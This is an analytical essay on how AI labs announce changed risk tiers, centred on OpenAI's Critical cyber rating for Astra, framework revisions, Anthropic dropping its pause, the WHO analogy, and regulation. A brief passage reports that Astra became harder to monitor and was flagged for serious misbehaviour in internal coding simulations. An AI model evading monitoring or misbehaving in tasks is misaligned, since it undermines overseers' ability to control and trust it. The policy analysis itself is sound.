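Once the tier was definite, it became less prominent in the headlines. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) both led with the restrictions. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (AsiaOne, 2026) described a capability tier well without naming it. These few examples were chosen less systematically than the August headlines, but they suggest that an editor can explain such an announcement quite well by saying what the model can do and what the company has done about it.

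In a fourth headline, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) added "releases it anyway", which misleadingly implies that OpenAI had ignored its own warning. The framework allowed the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had judged Astra's to be adequate. People may well doubt that judgement, but this is different from saying that OpenAI ignored the warning.

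Earlier reporting had made the misunderstanding more likely. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly", so readers who remembered this would have seen the release of a Critical model as a broken promise.

The order of events was also confusing. OpenAI held Astra back in August, when it suspected that Astra was Critical, then released it in September, when it was sure. To someone who follows only the tier and the company's actions, the restrictions seem to weaken as the evidence of danger gets stronger, unless they know that the safeguards had changed in the meantime. OpenAI did explain this, but the apparent contradiction was easier to fit in a headline than the paragraph needed to explain it.

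Security agencies can also confuse capability with risk. *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, reported that OpenAI had placed Astra at the "highest cybersecurity risk level" and advised organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. The advice is sensible whether Critical refers to capability or to risk, since other developers may soon have equally capable models with weaker safeguards. The mistake probably did little harm to people who defend computer systems, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether Astra is safe to use or whether OpenAI should have released it.

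OpenAI gave readers some reason to expect further rises. It ended its 1 September announcement by warning that the models after Astra "will demand more of us". Since the warning was about new models, it is reasonable to expect a trend. But Astra is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, which is OpenAI's top tier, so ratings in that category can't rise any further. Even a much more capable model will get the same rating, and readers waiting for a higher tier as a sign of growing danger will not see one.

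### Investors and lower ratings

None of the coverage described here includes an event study, so it supports no conclusion about whether investors thought a higher tier was good or bad news. A share price may move after an announcement for reasons unrelated to the change of tier. An event study would be the proper way to check, because it estimates how the share would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market, and tests whether the difference from its actual movement is larger than its usual daily variation.

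The August announcement would be a poor subject for a study of share prices because it came on a Friday, at the end of a week in which Meta had disclosed a break-in and the White House had briefed companies on new rules. The September announcement combined the Critical rating with news of an imminent product, so either could have caused a rise in the shares of a company that works with OpenAI.

All of these announcements concerned higher tiers. The closest to a downward move was the release of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, under ASL-2. Even if the public had been visibly relieved, that would only show how people compare two products. A lab lowering the rating of a model it had already released, as Anthropic said it might do with Opus 4, would be harder to interpret. People would have to decide whether the lab had learned that the model was less capable than it feared or no longer wanted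 to pay for the safeguards.

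## Changes to the scale itself

A model's rating can also change because the lab has redefined the tier. Suppose a lab scores models from 0 to 100, sets the threshold for its top tier at 60 and later lowers it to 50. A model that scores 55 then moves up a tier without having changed. Redefining a tier can also hide a real improvement. If one model scores 55 and its successor scores 65, but the lab has meanwhile raised the threshold from 60 to 70, both models get the same rating.

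A lab can also keep the threshold but change what it must do when a model crosses it. The rating still means the same thing, but a tier that used to stop a release might now require only more monitoring. People who remember the old rule may think the lab has broken a promise when it is following the new rule.

Changes to the scale are easy to miss because the tiers usually keep their names. Headlines give a rating as "Critical" without adding "as defined in April 2025". To compare ratings from before and after a revision, someone has to rate the same model under both versions. Outsiders can try this if the lab has published both sets of definitions and enough of its test results.

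### OpenAI's first scale and its replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI planned to score each model twice in each area, once without safeguards and once with them. The score with safeguards determined what the company could do with the model. It could release a model that scored Low or Medium, and it could keep developing one that scored High but not release it. If a model scored Critical, only work to make it safer could continue.

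Good safeguards could lower a model's rating. Even a model rated Critical without safeguards could go on sale if they lowered its rating to Medium. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

The April 2025 version replaced the two scores with a single capability rating and a separate judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. Safeguards can no longer lower a model's tier. A model that scored Medium with safeguards under the first version could be just as capable and well protected as one rated High under the second.

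OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as making the requirements stronger and clearer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, agreed that the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. The first version looked firmer because it required a particular score, but OpenAI would have decided that score itself.

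### The same ability under both versions

The 2025 version also changed which abilities count as Critical.

| What a model can do, before safeguards | Tier in December 2023 | Tier since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | None |
| Steal its own weights despite the company's security | Critical | None |
| Help anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
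| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its ratings, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that argument, pointing to how alarming the old Critical threshold for persuasion had been. People who check OpenAI's latest ratings will find no sign of that danger and could take its absence as good news. Some journalists also missed the change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed persuasion among the framework's risk areas 16 months after OpenAI had removed it.

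The last row matters for Astra. In 2023, a model qualified as Critical in cybersecurity if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed the wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's results fall well short of all software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into 10 of 22 targets in one internal test. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest.

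Under the 2023 wording, Astra might have been rated only High. It could still have qualified as Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, a criterion OpenAI worded identically in both versions. But when OpenAI explained the rating in plain language, it described the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, so the first Critical rating may have depended on the change from "all" to "many". If so, the revision made the highest rating easier to reach, whereas people usually suspect a company that rewrites its own rules of making it harder.

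### What Critical allowed

The 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified the safeguards the model would need. OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It had not published an update by the time it rated Astra Critical.

| Date | Development of a Critical model | Release of a Critical model |
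|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Safety work only, unless safeguards lowered the score to High | Only if safeguards lowered the score to Medium |
| April 2025 | None until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models | Only if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk |
| August 2026, when Astra might be Critical | OpenAI continued work that met stricter controls and paused the rest | OpenAI delayed it |
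| September 2026, when Astra was Critical | OpenAI continued under stricter safeguards | OpenAI released Astra, at first limiting its advanced cyber functions |

The last two rows show what OpenAI did under the April 2025 rules, and it is debatable whether its actions in August complied with them. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra on 7 August. The company could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that its stricter controls were the safeguards the rule required. But the framework required "extreme caution" even with models that OpenAI only forecast would become Critical. OpenAI published its clearest account of what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve on 1 September, more than three weeks later.

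The release fits the 2025 rules if one accepts OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards. It would also have fitted the 2023 rules if Astra had scored Medium with the safeguards in place, but OpenAI no longer gives these scores, so nobody can check whether it would have.

### The rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI announced another revision of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August, while it was still unsure about Astra. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The revision was meant to cover safeguards in both training and release, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

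Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. That understates the 2025 revision, which had already changed the tiers, the areas and the rules.

OpenAI described the change mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the framework "no longer fits" the systems OpenAI is building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) began by saying that the company was "rewriting the whole thing". Its headline also combined the revision of the scale with a rating that OpenAI had not yet confirmed, so someone who saw only the headline could have taken the new rules as proof of a new level of danger.

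OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers much of the same ground, including how the company contains, tests and monitors its models, but OpenAI presented it as an explanation of its practices. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether Critical will keep its meaning. If OpenAI raised the threshold for Critical, Astra could drop to High without losing any of its abilities. If it added a tier above Critical, a more capable model could once again move up, but people might start to see Critical as a middling rating.

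### Anthropic gives up the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, changed the company's obligations more than its ratings. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development and release if a model reached a capability threshold before the required protections were ready. The new version also no longer mentioned ASL-4, a standard for more capable models that, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic had never clearly defined. Anthropic had planned protection against theft by the most capable states for that level, but version 3.0 made it a recommendation to the whole industry.

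Readers who expect "ASL-4" to be the next warning will therefore not see it, however capable the Claude models become, unless Anthropic brings the level back.

The pause had always had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but many people had understood the commitment to be binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

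Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every leading developer. It said that if it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that specifying protections for models well beyond the current ones was too rigid. The first argument could be correct, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, so people who already distrust the company have little reason to be persuaded by it.

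The revision also changed the next threshold for automated AI research. Previously, a model had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 instead required a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model that could replace the entry-level researcher but sped up progress by only 50% would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic has since updated this threshold again, so test results are a better guide to whether its models are getting closer to automating research than whether the company has announced a crossing.

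Williams and Freund's first reaction to the revision was "rather negative", mainly because it dropped the pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to others. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had promised to publish reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, along with a list of safety goals. They also preferred honesty about Anthropic's limits to a commitment it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

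Dropping the pause also gives Anthropic less reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Each declaration is therefore weaker evidence of danger than before, but the absence of one is more reassuring.

### The WHO and phase 6

Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of changing its scale during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The WHO used six phases to describe the threat of pandemic influenza, and on 11 June it moved to phase 6, the highest. The phases measured how widely a new virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, described the pandemic as moderate in severity when she announced the move.

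Until early May, a page on the WHO's website said that a pandemic would cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed those words after a journalist asked about them, roughly five weeks before it declared phase 6. Critics, including members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, later accused the organisation of loosening its definition so that it could declare a pandemic. Drug companies stood to gain, because some governments had agreed to buy vaccines if the WHO declared phase 6.

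The WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal definition. It had also finished revising the phases in February 2009, after about two years of work and before anyone had identified the new virus. By this account, the WHO had corrected a misleading web page but had not changed the threshold.

In 2011, an independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing by the WHO or of commercial influence on its decisions. But it criticised the organisation for describing pandemics inconsistently and for being slow to admit that this had contributed to the confusion. It also faulted the WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, and found the system of phases needlessly complicated.

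As far as the committee could tell, the critics were wrong about the motive, but their confusion was reasonable. The public wanted to know how deadly the virus was, and the WHO's best-known rating didn't measure that. The WHO's correction also looked suspicious because it came shortly before a decision that the old wording would have made harder to defend. OpenAI's capability tiers have a problem similar to the WHO rating's, since they don't measure residual risk.

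### Better knowledge or easier rules

A lab that never revised its scale would have to keep using thresholds it wrote before it knew much about the dangers. The first version of OpenAI's scale had two tiers that turned out to play no part in the company's decisions, and a cyber threshold that, read literally, a model could meet only by breaking all software. Correcting such problems makes later ratings more useful, though harder to compare with earlier ones.

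A revision just before an unwelcome rating still invites suspicion. Suppose one lab in ten would change a threshold to avoid such a rating, and would always do so in the two months before it. Suppose also that honest labs revise their scales at random times, on average every 16 months, which was the gap between OpenAI's first two versions. An honest revision would then fall in those two months one time in eight. Seeing a revision there should raise the chance that the lab is trying to avoid the rating from 10 to 47 per cent.

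But honest revisions are probably also more common when a model gets close to a threshold, because that is when a lab learns most about the threshold. If an honest lab had an even chance of revising its scale in those two months, the figure would be only 18 per cent. The timing is therefore some evidence of a bad motive, but weaker evidence than it looks.

It helps to check who gains from the change. Astra still received a Critical rating under the revised scale, and OpenAI says the new monitoring it announced with the rewrite uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Neither fact suggests an attempt to escape the rules, though OpenAI could still loosen them for later models. A Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), gave sceptics more reason for doubt, though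 the company disputes it.

The WHO could show that it had finished its new phases before the virus appeared. OpenAI can't show this for the next version of its framework, which it announced after Astra's test results had come in. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it wrote in April 2025, well before Astra, that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

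## How to word an announcement of a changed tier

A lab can't control how editors report a changed rating or how readers interpret it, but it chooses the wording of its announcement. The announcement can have eight parts, each meant to prevent a particular mistake.

| Part of the announcement | Mistake it should prevent | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Present tier and what it rates | Confusing what a model could do with the risk, or with a coming attack | Inferred |
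| Reason for the change | Thinking the model has changed when only the evidence or the scale has | Untested |
| Established or precautionary | Taking a later correction for a retreat | Tested |
| Position relative to the threshold | Assuming that a new tier means a large step | Tested |
| Earlier ratings | Seeing a trend in a single move | Tested for uneven histories, untested for steadily rising ones |
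| Safeguards and residual risk | Assuming that the danger follows the tier | Inferred |
| What each audience should do | Worrying without acting, or carrying on as before | Inferred |
| Review date and what would reverse the rating | Taking a provisional rating as final | Inferred for the date, untested for the conditions |

"Tested" means an experiment has compared people who got this kind of information with people who didn't, though none of these experiments involved AI ratings. "Inferred" means experience with other hazards suggests the advice would help. "Untested" means the advice rests on reasoning alone.

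### What the tier rates and why it changed

The first sentence should state what the model can do, because many people will read no further. "Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems" makes sense to someone who has never seen OpenAI's framework, and an editor can't easily turn it into "critical risk". The lab should add that the rating is not a warning of a particular attack. The confusion over the WHO's pandemic phases in 2009 is the main reason to expect this to help.

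The lab should then say whether the model, the evidence, its own caution or the scale has changed. Readers need the reason to draw the right conclusion, but it may not stop them from expecting another rise. Thinking about possible reasons did not remove the trend effect in Hohle and Teigen's experiments. A lab can give the actual reason and say what it implies, for example: "The model has not changed since July. We ran a harder test." That might do more to keep readers from expecting another rise, but nobody has checked.

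### How sure the lab is

The best evidence for calling a rating provisional comes from research on vaccines. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, showed 800 people a statement by an invented health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one of the four versions expressed no doubt, and another said the finding was uncertain without explaining why. The other two gave a reason for the uncertainty, either that few people had been vaccinated so far or that patients were difficult to track. Participants then saw new evidence that the statement was wrong. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not seem to do harm.

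The authority in the experiment had been too reassuring, whereas a lab that withdraws a precautionary rating has been too alarming. People may forgive one mistake more easily than the other. The experiment more closely matches a lab that rates a model *below* a threshold, admits some doubt, and later finds that the model was above it.

Admitting uncertainty probably does little to reduce trust at the time. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a 2023 list of practices for AI developers, suggests that transparency can increase public trust. That benefit may not extend to disclosing doubt, but having disclosed it may help a lab if it later has to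 change the rating.

The word "precautionary" could also lead people to dismiss the warning. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports three experiments, with 6,489 people in total, which found that people react more strongly to signs that evidence is poor than to signs that it is good. So a lab should say what it has found and what is missing ("we have tested 20 of 40 systems") instead of leaving people to guess that it has almost no evidence.

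"Cannot rule out" is a poor way to express doubt, because it can mean anything from 1 to 30 per cent and because it is negative. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, who saw less scientific consensus behind an outcome, and less evidence for it, when a negative phrase such as "it is unlikely" described its low probability than when an equivalent positive phrase such as "there is a small chance" did. The experiments were about climate projections, but a lab loses nothing by writing "there is about a 30 per cent chance that the model meets the threshold".

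Test scores show how far the model is from the threshold. In the avalanche experiments, seeing the exact level of danger made people rely less on the previous rating. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, few people would have imagined a leap in capability if the announcement had put the model's scores next to its predecessor's.

Detailed results could help attackers, so a lab can publish how many systems the model broke into without explaining how. A lab with a public pass mark might adjust its tests to keep the model just below it. However, labs already set such marks privately, and outsiders can only catch this kind of adjustment if they know the mark.

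### A history that only goes up

Including earlier ratings in the announcement helps when they are uneven, because an irregular history removed the trend effect in Hohle and Teigen's experiments. But the highest cybersecurity rating among OpenAI's models has only risen, so including the full history would probably strengthen readers' expectation of another rise.

Leaving out earlier models' ratings wouldn't stop readers from extrapolating. SecurityBrief Asia repeated OpenAI's sentence about the High ratings of earlier models, but any reporter could have looked them up. The company's next models probably will be more capable, so it's reasonable to extrapolate to them. Readers would be mistaken only if they expected the announced model itself to become more capable, since it will mostly stay as it is.

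The lab should therefore make two predictions, one about this model's rating and one about when it will build a more capable model. It should already have the second if it has signed the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories must estimate, and justify, when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. Nobody has tested whether readers would adopt the lab's forecast in place of their own.

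### The remaining danger and what to do about it

When OpenAI released Astra, it listed seven points about the model's safety. One was that the model had become harder to monitor. Another was that Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anyone who read both could see that the risk had not simply gone up or down with the tier. But OpenAI did not say whether it thought Astra posed more or less overall risk to the public than Sol. That is what most people want to know, and a lab should give its best judgement even if it is unsure.

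An announcement should also tell readers what to do. On 1 September, OpenAI usefully warned customers that extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT might have to review a paused action, while a task run through the API would stop. The announcement had no comparable advice for a hospital's IT staff, who may never use Astra but may have to defend against something like it.

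Experience with other hazards suggests that an announcement should include advice. Skiers may be following the travel advice attached to avalanche levels, and a higher volcanic alert level at Whakaari changed little because nobody's plans required much to change. The general public will often need to do nothing new, and the lab should say so and explain why. Otherwise, people may panic or ignore the change.

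### Review dates

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, it said what could reverse the decision but gave no date for reviewing it. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it gave neither a date nor a test for settling the question.

A review date commits the lab to reconsider the rating, as an expiry date commits the US government to reconsider a terrorism alert. But a precautionary rating should not lapse automatically on that date, because the model will still have whatever abilities it had before. If the lab isn't ready to decide by then, it should keep the rating, explain the delay and set a new date.

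### A precautionary upward move

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, uses High and Critical as capability tiers for cybersecurity. Its draft announcement might look like this.

> **Larkfield 5 and critical cyber capabilities**
>
> Our latest evaluations of Larkfield 5 indicate significant advances in cybersecurity, so we cannot rule out that the model has reached the Critical tier. Our previous models were in the High tier. We are strengthening our safeguards and will share more later.

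Everything in the draft is true, but the headline leaves out the uncertainty, and a reader can't tell what Critical means, how likely it is or when Larkfield will know. The next version includes all eight parts.

> **Larkfield delays new model to test its hacking skills.** Larkfield 5 may be able to break into many well-defended computer systems. It is at least High on our scale and may be Critical, so we are treating it as Critical until we finish testing. These ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards, and are not warnings of an attack. We are changing the rating because the model broke into 9 of the first 20 systems we tried. Larkfield 4, which we rated High, broke into 3. A Critical model can break into at least 20 of all 40, and we think there is about a 30 per cent chance that Larkfield 5 can. Only 60 of our staff can use the model, so the main danger for now is that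 someone steals it, and we have tightened security to prevent that. Customers don't need to do anything. If you look after computer systems, we recommend planning how you would install urgent security updates within a day. We expect to build a Critical model within a year, even if this is not one. We will publish the full results by 30 September. If the model breaks into fewer than 20 systems, we will rate it High.

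Larkfield's headline reports a delay because editors tend to lead with the action anyway. In August, Axios led with OpenAI slowing Astra's release. The headline is also hard to shorten misleadingly, though an editor can always write a new one. Help Net Security wrote of "potential critical cyber capabilities", and an editor short of space could have deleted "potential" and the headline would still have read well. Larkfield's headline makes no sense without "to test", and it is still true if cut off after "new model". A lab that isn't delaying anything could write "Larkfield tests whether new model can hack secure systems".

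Wording such as "at least High" and "may be Critical" gives a range that the final result will narrow, so people may see that result as progress instead of a reversal.

### A downward move

Suppose the finished tests put the model below the threshold. Larkfield's first draft celebrates.

> **Larkfield 5 no longer Critical**
>
> We are pleased to announce that Larkfield 5 does not pose a critical risk. After further testing, we have returned it to High and removed the additional restrictions. It will be available to everyone from Monday.

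The phrase "no longer" suggests that the model has become weaker. "Does not pose a critical risk" confuses capability with risk and sounds like an all-clear, which is how some people might have read the lowered alert level at Whakaari. Sceptics will also notice that the rating fell just before the product went on sale. A better version addresses these problems directly.

> Tests put Larkfield 5 at High, one tier below Critical. High is still a serious rating, because the model can attack reasonably well-defended computer systems without human help. On 2 September we treated it as Critical because we had not finished testing it. In the completed tests, it broke into 16 of 40 systems, and the threshold for Critical is 20. The model is as capable as it was on 2 September, but we know more about it. We will release it on 12 October, lifting the limit on who can use it but keeping the controls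 against theft and the filters that block requests for help with hacking. More people will be able to try to misuse the model, so the risk to the public will be higher than in September, although the rating is lower. People who look after computer systems will still need their plans for urgent updates, because we still expect to build a Critical model within a year. We will test Larkfield 5 again by 31 March, or sooner if anyone finds a way to make it much better at hacking, and will rate it Critical if it reaches the threshold.

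This headline still names the serious tier even if an editor trims the end. The score of 16 also shows that the model is near the top of High.

A company would most like to cut the sentence about rising risk. But a precautionary rating often delays a release and withdrawing it often permits one, so the public's exposure can grow just as the tier falls. Someone who saw only the lower tier would think exposure had shrunk. A statement from an outside tester who had seen the results would do more than any wording to answer the suspicion that Larkfield lowered the rating to sell the product.

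### What California and the EU require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's voluntary code both cover much of what belongs in an announcement, but neither requires a public announcement whenever a rating changes. The disclosure rules in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* mostly concern what large developers publish. Under the EU code, companies give most of the information to the European Commission's AI Office.

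| Part of the announcement | What large developers must publish in California | What signatories must give the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Present tier and what it rates | How they define and assess thresholds, which may have several tiers | Measurable tiers based on capability, including one that the model has not reached |
| Reason for the change | A justification for material changes to the framework, but not for a changed rating | How and why they updated the framework or a model's report |
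| Certainty and position | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | All relevant test results, with the safety margin |
| Earlier ratings | Nothing specific | How the model differs from their others on the market |
| Safeguards and residual risk | Summaries of other steps taken under the framework | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a comparison with the risk without safeguards |
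| What each audience should do | Intended uses and general restrictions | How they expect people to use the model |
| Review and reversal | How they decide when to update the framework | What would undo the case for the model's safety |

California requires a developer to publish its risk summaries when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Before that, the developer only has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. So this section did not require OpenAI to tell the public in August that Astra might be Critical. A lab that lowered the rating of a model already on sale, without modifying it, would also have no new report to publish.

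The law leaves the quality of these disclosures largely to the companies. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for them. Developers may also remove details to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe the kind of information removed and explain why. The most useful rule for wording may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could discourage a developer from presenting a lower capability tier as proof that a model is safe.

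The European rules come closer to requiring the eight parts, but the public may see little of what companies report. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and to update the report if one occurs. For its most capable models, a company must generally send an update at least every six months. Each update includes a list of changes with reasons, a version number and a date. But companies have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

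The European Commission says the Code of Practice's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies with that law.

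### What regulators could add

Regulators could start by requiring announcements to use common labels that show whether the tier describes capability, safeguards or residual risk, and whether the rating is established or precautionary. The EU's code adds to the confusion. It calls its tiers "systemic risk tiers" although companies must define them by capability, and elsewhere it gives "critical" as an example of a risk score.

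Common tiers, with Critical meaning the same at every company, would make companies' classifications easier to compare. Without them, people might see agreement where there is little. Hohle and Teigen found that two forecasters with different probabilities seemed to agree more when they revised them in the same direction than in opposite directions. Similarly, if two labs both announce upward moves, people may conclude that the labs agree about the danger, even if one lab's top tier is close to the other's lowest.

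The case against common tiers is that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds. OpenAI soon had to replace its first set, and a regulator would probably take longer to correct a mistake. Common labels for the kind of rating avoid this problem because they don't depend on the thresholds. The advice to introduce these labels is untested, like the advice on common tiers.

Regulators should also make developers announce a scale revision before issuing a rating under it. California gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material modification to its framework, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A developer could change a threshold on 1 September, rate a model under the new one on 2 September and publish the new definition at the end of the month. For four weeks, readers would apply the old definition to the new rating.

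A stricter rule would require the lab to rate its current models under both the old and new versions of its framework for the first six months. This would have helped in August, when OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework while Astra's rating was still undecided, as Constantin reported. The extra work would be small if the lab could reuse its test results. The WHO's experience suggests that the rule would also protect honest issuers, who could show immediately whether a change in wording had affected the rating.

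Downward moves need as much prominence as upward ones. American television networks gave less prominence to drops in the terrorism alert level than to rises. A regulator cannot and should not dictate news coverage, but it can require a company to publish both kinds of announcement in the same place, send them to the same people and add a dated note to the original page. Someone who finds the August announcement in a search would then learn what happened next. OpenAI's (2026) system card for Astra includes a dated list of later changes, which shows that such a note is easy to add.

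A company would like to publicise a lower rating, so a rule requiring equal prominence could give it a free advertisement. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the announcement of a lower rating to state which protections the company is removing and what danger remains.

### A trial of wordings

Much of this advice could be tested in a single online experiment. Each participant would read one announcement from an invented lab, reporting a move up or down a tier in one of three wordings that differ in how much the lab explains. This would require six groups.

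| Wording | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Bare | The new tier and the previous one |
| Explained | The same, with the reason for the change and whether the rating is precautionary |
| Full | All eight parts, including the exact score |

The scale should have at least four tiers, so that the model can reach level 3 from either level 2 or level 4. On a scale with only High and Critical, an upward move ends at Critical and a downward move at High, so researchers could not separate the effect of direction from the effect of tier. The full wording should give the same score in both directions. Participants who read the bare wording could reasonably use the direction as a clue to the model's position within level 3. Those who read the full wording would already know the score, so they would be making a mistake if they judged the present danger differently after a rise than after a fall.

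Participants should answer separate questions about how dangerous the model is now, what its next rating will be and what rating the lab's next model will get, because judgements of the present and the future moved in opposite directions in the avalanche experiments. They should also say whether the tier measures capability or risk, how much they trust the lab and what they would do. Finally, they should learn that the lab has reversed the rating, and rate their trust again. This would show whether admitting uncertainty protects trust in a lab that was too alarming as well as it protected trust in the health authority that was too reassuring.

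To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393 people,

or 2,358 in all. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If ratings of danger on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25, it would be 5 points.

With 393 people in each group, the trial is large enough to show whether one wording makes people more worried than another, or whether direction matters for a given wording, but not to show reliably that the full wording makes direction matter less. That requires comparing two differences, each with its own random error. The trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.28 standard deviations in the effect of direction. Having the same chance of detecting a reduction of 0.2 would take twice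 as many people, roughly 4,700 in total. Since this is the most important comparison, a lab or regulator that can afford the larger trial should run it.

Even the larger trial would leave out journalists, who decide which words most people see. In a second, smaller trial, journalists could each write a headline for one of Larkfield's two announcements of a move to a higher tier. Of the August headlines that named the tier, 37.5 per cent left out the hedge. If the weak draft led to the same rate and the improved version cut it to 15 per cent, a trial with about 60 journalists for each version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
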